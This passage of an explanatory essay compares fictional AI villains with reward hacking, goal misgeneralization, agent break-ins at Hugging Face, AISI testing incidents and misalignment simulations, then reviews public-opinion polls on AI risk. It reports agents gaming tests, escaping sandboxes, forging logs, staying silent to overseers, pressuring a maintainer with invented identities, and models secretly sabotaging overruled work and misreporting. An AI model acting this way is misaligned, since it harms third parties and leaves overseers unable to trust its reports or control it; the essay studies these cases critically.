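*p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ),

where the left side is the probability of τ if an agent pursuing some goal produced it, and the right side is its probability if a goalless device did. This excludes an agent that falls into a pit or gets stuck against a wall, which is a failure of capability.

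In another of their games, the agent earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Training had taught the agent to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than only as a means of opening chests.

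*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system with a wrong goal may do worse if developers make it better at predicting the results of its actions, because it will then plan more competently towards that goal. The paper also mentions a conjecture that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, answered questions about how to commit crimes because it had learned such a goal. Its training rewarded helpful answers, and the helpfulness may have carried over to requests the developers never meant it to serve. This is hard to verify. In a small game, researchers can move the coin and watch what the system does, but the corresponding experiment is much less clear for a language model that does thousands of different things.

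More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explores how to make such rare levels count for more. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000. An agent that always runs right, and always misses the coin there, averages 9.99 points out of a possible 10, so correcting it would barely raise the average score. Regret is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score, so this agent's regret on the odd level is the full 10 points. Training to minimize the worst regret therefore concentrates on the levels that expose the wrong goal. The paper proves that an agent that came close to this target would not misgeneralize in this way. In its experiments on simple grid worlds, existing regret-based training methods did better than ordinary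 ones, though they did not always reach the target.

### Reward hacking in recent models

Reward hacking is easier to observe in today's models, particularly in programming, where automatic tests usually supply the score. METR (2026), which measures what AI models can do, found it in June when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

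METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests.

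The estimate of the model's ability then depended on how METR scored these attempts. Suppose a model gets ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves five honestly, cheats on three and fails two. Counting the cheating as failure gives five successes out of ten, and so a time horizon of about eight hours. Counting it as success gives eight out of ten, and so a horizon longer than eight hours. Leaving out those three tasks gives five out of seven, which also points to a longer horizon but rests on less evidence.

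METR's real figures were much further apart.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It also warns that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

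Because the cheating was fairly open and OpenAI's monitoring had caught other misbehaviour, METR thought worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. METR might worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. This argument is reasonable, but it makes good behaviour hard to interpret.

Other developers' models do similar things. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 difficult repair jobs from three large open-source programs, after removing the finished repairs and blocking the internet. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, first in the program's stored history and then, in some cases, across the rest of the disk. They did this mostly on the harder jobs. One model remembered that a repair existed and tried to download it. When that failed, it worked out a solution itself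 from the code.

Some of this counts as cheating only because it happened in a test. At work, a programmer who remembers that a bug already has an official fix should look it up. Gui allows for this by treating searches of the program's later history as the mildest category. METR's examples, in which the model sought hidden tests and answers, are harder to excuse.

Gui suspects that the models learned the shortcut in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. The study didn't train any models, so this remains an interpretation, but it has some independent support. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 13.9% of attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained heavily by trial and error with automatic scoring. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, the rate for its sibling DeepSeek-V3 on the same test was 0.6%. The survey calls the comparison suggestive, which is a fair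 description because it covers only one pair of models.

If training creates the habit, training should also be able to remove it. Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost none of it in Gui's study, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had exploit rates of 0% in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. But a good result on one test may not carry over to another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in text-based games and let models play many games in a row. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, exploited the loopholes, while Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. Those three often needed several games to find the loophole, but after using it once they almost always used it again. The paper calls this "addictive". A plainer explanation is that the record of earlier games stays in the text the model reads, which gives it an example of a winning method.

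### How far HAL and VIKI work as analogies

HAL arguably resembles these systems more closely than any other famous villain. *The HAL dilemma* (2025), an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that people worry too much about machines that become conscious and rebel, and too little about machines that do what they are told. It compares AI agents to a fairy-tale genie who grants a wish as spoken rather than as meant. One of its examples is YouTube's recommendation system, which maximized viewing time by promoting controversy and misinformation. This could happen without anyone at YouTube wanting it, because the company had chosen a measure that was easy to count, much as the owner of the cleaning robot did.

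In Clarke's story, the people who built HAL to be truthful were not the ones who ordered it to keep a secret. A real AI agent can be in a similar position, because it receives instructions from its developer, the business that uses it and the customer, who may never have spoken to one another.

The engineers' confidence in HAL is another good match for real AI risk. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide to AI accidents, assesses HAL as though it were a real case. It rates HAL's potential to escape control as 2 based on the voyage, because HAL breaks protocol to avoid a shutdown, but as 0 based on what was known beforehand, because engineers had called HAL perfectly safe.

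But the Brookings essay is wrong to describe the danger as obedience when it claims that current AI systems "pursue the goals we give them with relentless efficiency". GPT-5.6 Sol used some methods that METR's tasks prohibited, so in those cases it was disobeying. The CoinRun agent's reward matched its designers' wishes exactly, and the agent still learned to do something else. Even one of the essay's own examples, a model that learns to win approval at the expense of the truth, is a poor fit, because its users asked it for the truth.

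HAL and VIKI go wrong because the orders people gave them didn't match what those people meant. Reward hacking can happen even with clear orders if the score rewards the wrong behavior, and goal misgeneralization can happen even when the orders and the score are both right. A company could therefore give an AI agent carefully worded, consistent instructions and still have either problem.

The genie comparison also suggests that the machine misunderstands people, but language models are rather good at working out what people mean. Sermanet and colleagues gave Gemini the case of Bostrom's paperclip maker. With a set of rules in its prompt, Gemini approved of the machine stopping to ask its makers for clarification and rejected carrying on. The researchers concluded that an AI that misreads its instructions so badly is unlikely to be generally powerful.

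This is a fair objection to the literal genie, but their test measured what a model says about a dilemma, not what it does when a shortcut is available. The stories were also familiar ones that Gemini had recalled to make the questions. A student can know what an exam is for and still copy the answers. Similarly, a model could correctly explain the purpose of a programming task and then use whatever method of getting a high score its training has reinforced.

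The difference matters most when people try to fix the problem. Kirk can defeat Nomad by argument because Nomad acts on an argument, and Asimov's characters can redraft a law that has gone wrong. Better wording has some effect on language models too. Gui cites earlier audits in which models used forbidden methods less when the prompt named them. But in CoinRun the reward was already correct, so there was nothing to redraft. Moving the coin in a few of the training levels helped instead.

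## How recorded AI failures compare with the fictional villain

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company. The agents left a long written record of their actions and reasoning, so this case provides the fullest answers to the five questions from the opening section.

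### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must use one named flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do.

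Some ExploitGym tasks were accidentally impossible because the named flaw gave no route to the flag. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July, one found that it could leave messages in an internal service from which all the agents fetched software, and it asked for help there. Others soon found the messages, and one wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July.

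Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could produce the right one without attacking anything. But they had also read the paper on ExploitGym, and they concluded that a scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the named flaw. They therefore tried to make it look as if they had used it. Some built easier versions of the programs they had to attack and tried to swap them in, while others looked for ways to forge their own records.

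The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier tests, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers. OpenAI later established that they had run code on 41 machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running at the same moment for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later.

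The agents had been wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test never checked the records, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out.

### What the agents were after

The agents were reward hacking, whether they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, as METR concluded, or looking for solutions online, as OpenAI says. METR had an AI system sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and roughly 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' runs. METR's account fits better with the fact that the agents could already produce the flags, but METR did not have time to check the sorting carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

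Hatred is not among the seven motives METR listed. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In the reasoning METR read, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, which contradicts Fortune's suggestion that the models might not have thought of their work as cheating. One agent's stated reason for carrying on was "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

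The agents' scruples affected a few decisions, but they were inconsistent. One agent refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials to explore them. A third vetoed a plan to e-mail a researcher from a computer the agents had already broken into and ask for access to a dataset. It considered this social engineering, meaning tricking a person into giving something away. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

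This behaviour most likely comes from the impossible tasks and the models' training. There are 198 tasks, 22% of the 898, that no OpenAI model has ever solved, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board, so part of the difference may come from how long they kept trying.

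Training had rewarded similar behaviour before. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a test website that offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, gained full control of the machine and used it to change the time. It received a reward because the post now met the requirement. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model that led the attack. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

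An agent with an impossible task is in a position a little like HAL's, since it can't succeed by any permitted route. But the agent's instructions, unlike HAL's, were clear and consistent, and they allowed it to use only the named flaw. It could have given up or reported that the task was broken, but its training had apparently made it much more likely to keep trying.

Unlike HAL and Skynet, the agents also did not fight for their own survival. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs, because the results might help the others cheat. In one message, an agent was asked to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent hesitated because it had a large budget left, then decided "Sacrifice rational." When Hugging Face cut off access, at least one of the remaining agents assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. The agents' willingness to end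 their runs is consistent with the argument about instrumental goals, because an agent that thought it had already spoiled its own chance of passing had little to lose by stopping. A system whose goal required it to keep running would have an incentive to avoid being stopped.

### Many agents, and the scorer they tried to fool

AM becomes a single mind by linking three computers. OpenAI's agents remained separate and sometimes got in each other's way, even though about 95% of those in the attack were copies of the same research model. They set up mailboxes and made rules about who could change shared files. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent.

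The agents also had no ruler. The most prominent organizer on the board sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, but it did not lead the break-in and seemed to lose interest in it. None of the agents issued a threat or a demand. They were strikingly helpful to one another, though, and often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks.

The agents did not extend this helpfulness to the people running the test. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it. This is one of the more worrying findings because developers increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and a monitor that sides with the agents it watches would be of little use.

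The deception was real but narrow. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% succeeded in faking some entries, though all the fakes METR found were small tests. In the reasoning METR read, the target was always the automated scorer. A few agents did try to mislead people, for example by attaching harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files they sent to Hugging Face. Unlike a typical film villain, the agents wrote down their plans in plain English and made no effort to hide this reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record could have read it.

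### The alarms that people misjudged

OpenAI had warning of the behaviour two months before the break-in. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that could not reach a file left a note in the same internal service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the service down, and investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The managers in charge of incident response had still not understood that the agents were communicating, and by the next day agents were communicating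 again.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July. Axios headlined its report *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

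In *2001*, HAL says no computer of its series has ever made a mistake. OpenAI's staff had no such assurance, but they treated the alarms as separate technical faults. They fixed the flaw the agents had used, but left the impossible tasks in place and kept testing a model whose training had overlapped with the first message board.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also tested models with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in a commercial product. Their tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI measured this itself and has an interest in reassuring customers, but the result suggests that the July runs are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see such behaviour.

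### Other failures from the same summer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents working on a cybersecurity challenge took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

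Here the deception reached a person outside the test. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The attempts failed and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026).

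Humans contributed to this incident more directly than usual. AISI had disabled some safeguards and deliberately connected the agents to the open internet. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, it also had not explicitly told them what they must not do there. The case is therefore weaker evidence of disobedience than the break-in at Hugging Face, where the instructions ruled out other methods. Still, most human testers would know not to invent people to put pressure on a stranger, even without a written rule.

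None of these agents seems to have objected to its task. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes some simulations in which models do object. Like the blackmail experiment Anthropic published in 2025, these simulations took place in invented workplaces and harmed nobody.

In one simulation, an AI laboratory plans to remove the parts of a model associated with introspection. The agent running the experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, has objected that the model would lose the ability to withdraw its consent, and the team has overruled it. In one run, Gemini secretly altered the job so that it left the model unchanged, then reported a normal result. It confessed when the project leader asked detailed questions. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Eleven other models hid an intervention only once in a combined 220 runs, although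 many interfered openly.

Claude models had a related failing when they acted as judges. Lynch and colleagues showed them records in which another model had refused an instruction, usually to help with mass surveillance or with an experiment meant to distress AI models, and asked only whether that model had complied. When the prompt warned that the honest answer would help train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly in 85.6% of 90 trials. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the rate was 16.7%. With the original warning and a stricter definition of compliance, the rate was 6.7%, mainly because the judge then usually declined to give a label.

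These models resemble VIKI more than AM or HAL, because they override people for what they treat as moral reasons. Many readers would sympathize with a judge model that tries to preserve a refusal to help with mass surveillance. But a developer can't rely on a model that falsifies results whenever their use conflicts with its moral judgement, which may be wrong.

The rates should be read cautiously and can't be used to rank one company's models against another's, because Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test. It hid its interference about as often in those runs as in the others, but there were too few runs to tell whether this affected its behavior.

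The real event that looks most like a grudge was a small dispute over matplotlib, a widely used piece of free software. An AI agent offered a change, a volunteer maintainer rejected it, and the agent then published a personal attack on him. Lynch and colleagues interpret the attack as an attempt to force him to reverse his decision, which would make it a means to an end. Under either reading, the agent did not need to awaken or build up 109 years of resentment, as AM did, to attack someone.

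### Harms without a villain

Under the International AI Safety Report's classification, most of the incidents above are malfunctions. Even the break-in at Hugging Face was not a loss of control as defined in the first section, because the two companies could stop the agents once they noticed them. The report's other two classes, malicious use and systemic risks, cover harms that can occur without a malfunction.

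In malicious use, the villain is a person, and the AI's help can be explained without giving it an aim of its own. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Marcus is closing his company and has secretly paid himself $35,000. He asks an AI agent to tell investors that $180,000 remains for them and to remove the record of the payment. GPT-5.5 altered company records in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In some runs, GPT-5.5 instead warned the investors without telling Marcus.

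OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and calls this a credible near-term threat. Criminals would want agents that are just as skilled but more obedient. Making agents better at following their users' intentions would therefore not help prevent this kind of harm, and could make it worse unless developers also train models to refuse harmful requests.

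Systemic risks can arise even when every AI agent does its work properly and every owner is satisfied with the result. Suppose the bookshop's agent now handles complaints honestly and well, so the owner dismisses two shop assistants. If thousands of shops do the same, young people lose a common first job, and customers with unusual problems can no longer find a person to talk to.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do most of that work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to consider what people want. People could gradually lose influence without any AI system seeking power.

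Suppose a government collects 70 units of tax from wages and 30 from company profits. A policy that halves wages and doubles profits would change its revenue from 100 units to 35 + 60 = 95, so the government would lose money by adopting it. If AI has already taken over most work, so that wages supply 20 units and profits 80, the same policy would raise revenue to 10 + 160 = 170, giving the government an incentive to adopt it even though it impoverishes workers.

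A fair objection is that governments care about more than revenue. Voters could remove a government that did this, and shareholders would receive some of the profits. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that political rights also depend partly on the state needing its citizens, and that those who profit from AI could use their wealth to influence politics. The argument assumes that AI will replace most human labour, which has not happened, and nobody has a good way to test the later steps. The scenario is also hard to film because there is nobody to fight and no particular day on which people lose.

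### The villains and the recorded failures compared

The 2026 incidents are good evidence that current models can cheat, cooperate and deceive without hating anyone, but they do not show what more capable systems would do. Those systems might cheat less because they could do the task honestly, or they might cheat as much and hide it better. OpenAI's agents were skilled at breaking into computers, but they misunderstood their own test, and METR saw no sign that they found a general way to fool the scorer.

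The record also contains only failures that somebody noticed. METR's inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had six days to go through more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of that model had joined the attack. METR did not catch the model lying, but could not rule that out.

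The last column of the table covers both the real incidents and the simulations.

| Question | Hateful machine (AM) | Logic-glitch villain (HAL, VIKI) | Recorded failures of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the motive? | Revenge on humanity | Obeying conflicting orders or a badly drawn rule | Usually passing a test; in some simulations, a moral objection |
| Where does the motive come from? | Self-awareness combined with confinement | Orders and rules that people wrote | Probably rewards in training, made worse by impossible tasks |
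| Does the danger show itself? | Yes, AM announces its hatred | HAL hides its intentions at first; VIKI ends in open force | Agents wrote their plans down, but staff missed or misjudged the signs; some simulated agents hid their actions |
| By what means does the harm come about? | Nearly unlimited power over bodies and surroundings | Life support, locked doors and robots | Exposed credentials, software flaws, false identities and false reports |
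| What part do people play? | They build war computers and become victims | They give bad orders and trust the machine too much | They set broken tasks, switch off safeguards, leave routes to the internet and continue after alarms |

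## What the public expects dangerous AI to be like

A common complaint is that the public expects a Terminator, a machine with a body and a will of its own that sets out to kill people. If that were true, most people would be watching for something very different from the incidents of summer 2026. Surveys can only partly test the complaint, because pollsters usually ask how worried people are and seldom what they picture. The surveys discussed here also come mostly from Britain and the United States. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, notes that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI.

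### A British survey from before ChatGPT

The best early evidence comes from *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. About 85% had heard of AI, and 622 of them wrote how they would describe it to a friend. Of these answers, 42% gave a plausible definition, such as computers that learn or make decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. The researchers consider "robots" a poorer answer because many robots aren't intelligent and AI doesn't need a body. They worry that people who picture a body will think about armed robots and overlook problems such as biased algorithms.

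Only 14 of the 622 people, about 2%, mentioned fiction. Six of them named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, a film about a robot boy who wants his adoptive mother to love him. Two named *The Terminator*, two named *Star Trek*, and nobody named *2001*. Cave and colleagues say these numbers are too small to support a conclusion. People can also get an idea of AI from a film without naming it.

The researchers then gave everyone a short definition of AI and showed them eight statements about its future. The statements came from earlier work by Cave and Dihal, who had sorted English-language stories about intelligent machines into four hopes, each with a matching fear. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited, and "likely" means a score of 8 to 10 on a similar scale.

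| Name | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Transform medicine so that we could live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Make us over-reliant and replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
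| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | Please us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |

Takeover by machines was therefore a familiar idea, but not the leading fear. Obsolescence was the best known of the eight and tied with alienation as the most feared, while ease and dominance seemed the most likely to come true. The 51% for obsolescence doesn't measure worry about jobs alone, because the statement also covers friendships and social life. The researchers admit they let it overlap with alienation by mistake.

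The label "uprising" also overstates what the question measured. Respondents never saw that word, only a statement about computers becoming more powerful than people, which involves no revolt, anger or killing. A person could find it likely because a computer had already beaten the world chess champion.

Men were more likely than women to know the uprising idea (48% against 39%), and Cave and colleagues suggest this may be because publishers and studios long aimed science fiction at boys. More surprisingly, better-off respondents knew the idea more often than poorer ones (47% against 39%), although British tabloids often illustrated AI stories with the Terminator.

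### What Americans compare AI with

Four years later, after ChatGPT had brought AI to a mass audience, *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) collected Americans' metaphors for AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers recruited about 1,000 people in most months through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked each person "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had them complete the sentence "AI is like…". They disabled copying and pasting and threw out answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, which left 11,790 metaphors. They used a program to group answers with similar meanings, then merged the groups into 20 types.

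The most common types were tool (10%), brain (10%), search engine (9%), assistant (8%) and robot (8%). Genie (4%), god (1%) and thief (0.5%) were less common.

Cheng and colleagues did not count fictional characters separately. Their examples of the robot type include both the Terminator and WALL-E, Pixar's gentle rubbish-collecting robot, whom one person described as "trying very hard to do the right thing". Even if every robot answer had meant a killer, killer robots would account for only about one answer in thirteen. But hostile images also appear in other types. One person chose the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, because "it will inevitably turn on its creator and destroy them", which is almost exactly the plot that bored Asimov in the 1930s.

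Most answers were friendly. The researchers scored each metaphor for warmth by using a language model to compare it with lists of words that people associate with kindness or coldness. Every type except the thief scored as warm on average. Over the study, warmth rose by 41% and the share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34%, as people turned from computers and search engines to teachers, friends and assistants. Robot metaphors also became more common.

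These findings have two limitations. About two-thirds of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the national figure, although the researchers describe their samples as representative. More importantly, the researchers asked how AI works, not how it might become dangerous. Someone who thinks of today's chatbots as search engines may still expect a future machine to behave like Skynet.

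### How people rank the dangers

When people choose among several dangers, practical ones generally come first. In a 2026 survey by King's College London, seven in ten people were worried about the economic effects of job losses to AI. More than half expected widespread unemployment, and one in five thought this could lead to civil unrest, caused by people rather than machines. Desmarais reports in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* that the survey covered more than 4,500 people in the UK, including students, young adults and employers as well as the general public.

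*Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), part of the British Social Attitudes series, asked a UK panel about eight uses of AI, from cancer scans to driverless cars, and listed possible concerns to tick for each. People most often chose over-reliance and inaccuracy. For instance, 57% were concerned that police officers would depend too much on facial recognition. Worry about jobs varied with the use and with politics. Among the most left-wing third of the panel, 62% thought care robots would lead to job losses, compared with 44% of the most right-wing third. For language models, the figures were 48% and 37%.

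These lists did not include machines seizing power. The one on facial recognition had nine concerns, including false accusations, leaked personal data and job cuts. Anyone afraid of an AI like Skynet would have had to tick "something else", so the results are poor evidence of how many people fear a takeover.

A poll for ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos is more useful here because it rated extinction and ordinary harms on the same scale. The Pulse of NH reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (October 2026) that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The figure was 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% for greater economic inequality. Human extinction came last, at 33%.

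The top answer closely matches the July break-in at Hugging Face and is the least cinematic of the five. The third answer, which sounds like loss of control, describes people who rely on AI so heavily that they forget how to decide for themselves. None of the five answers describes loss of control in the researchers' sense.

The poll did not include misinformation either, so it can't be ranked against jobs or extinction. The British panel's worry about inaccuracy was different, because it concerned systems that make mistakes about a tumour or a suspect, not people who use AI to spread lies. The evidence that people worry about jobs is much stronger. Dreksler and colleagues found that automation was one of the most prominent perceived risks across surveys, although most people in North America and Europe did not expect to lose their own job to AI in the next few years. In March 2026, Quinnipiac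 University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs.

### Polls on extinction, and what the wording does

Three American polls asked about the end of humanity in September and October 2026, after the summer's incidents. The London firm Public First ran the Politico poll online with 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, during a burst of news. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) notes that current and former Anthropic employees had just warned that AI could kill everyone. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second release under almost the same title, followed on 30 September with another national sample of adults. The third poll is ABC's.

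| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Very concerned about the same threat | 38% |
| Politico | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
| ABC | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Politico | Almost certain | 17% |

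A journalist could cite one real poll to say that nearly three-quarters of Americans fear extinction, or another to say that one in six expects it. The figures differ by 56 points, though the polls were taken only a few weeks apart, because the pollsters asked different questions and the rows combine different answers.

Quinnipiac's question made it easy to express concern, because it supplied the scenario, placed it in the future and added "could potentially". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could sensibly be "somewhat concerned", as most people would be about a 2% chance of dying on a flight. Politico offered a scale. According to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian report on the poll, the lower answers were a very small risk (chosen by 15%) and no threat (7%). "Moderate", which 26% chose, was therefore the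 middle of five answers, where people without a firm opinion tend to go.

A closed question can also create opinions. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 20 already worry about AI wiping out humanity, 30 have considered the idea and dismissed it, and 50 have never thought about it. A pollster asks how concerned they are. Being asked suggests to the 50 that serious people worry about this, and "somewhat concerned" sounds like a responsible answer, so 35 of them choose it. The pollster reports that 55% are concerned. If the pollster had instead asked everyone to name their biggest worry about AI, at most 20 would have mentioned extinction, and probably fewer, because some of those 20 worry more about their jobs.

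The 2019 survey shows a similar gap among real people. When respondents described AI in their own words, 7.7% expressed any anxiety. When they later read that computers might become more powerful than people, 45% were concerned. The two questions had different purposes, so wording can't account for the whole gap. Open questions also understate people's fears, since respondents leave out those that don't come to mind at that moment.

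Adding or removing an answer also clearly affects the results of policy questions. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured pausing AI development and 31% favoured continuing it. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four answers, and 47% chose slowing down, while only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

For these reasons, the order of the fears in the ABC poll is more reliable than any single percentage. Anything that leads people to call extinction a high risk should also lead them to say the same about hacking and jobs, yet extinction still came last. But "high risk" is ambiguous. Some of the 33% may think extinction is unlikely but so terrible that even a small chance counts as a high risk.

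The effect of the summer's incidents is less clear. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, when Quinnipiac had already reported that opinion was souring, well before the break-in at Hugging Face. Fear of extinction may have grown over the summer, but a question about daily life doesn't measure that. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll, published on 8 October, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, an answer compatible with almost any fear on the list.

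### How experts' answers differ

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short descriptions of what AI might do in future, ranging from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat", for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The results were more complicated than experts simply finding the scenarios the public fears less likely, as might be expected if those fears came from films.

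On the whole, the experts thought the scenarios more likely than the public did, and saw less risk and more benefit in them. The two groups gave similar ratings to AI that makes medical diagnoses and to criminal use of AI, but disagreed more about AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions. In their overall judgements, experts gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what is good or acceptable, and correcting the public's understanding of the technology would not remove it.

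This is good evidence of a general difference in outlook between the public and experts, but poor evidence about takeover. The overall result averages many scenarios unrelated to takeover. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so each scenario received about 234 ratings from the public but only about 25 from experts, and a comparison on any single scenario is rough. The experts also had a professional interest in AI turning out well.

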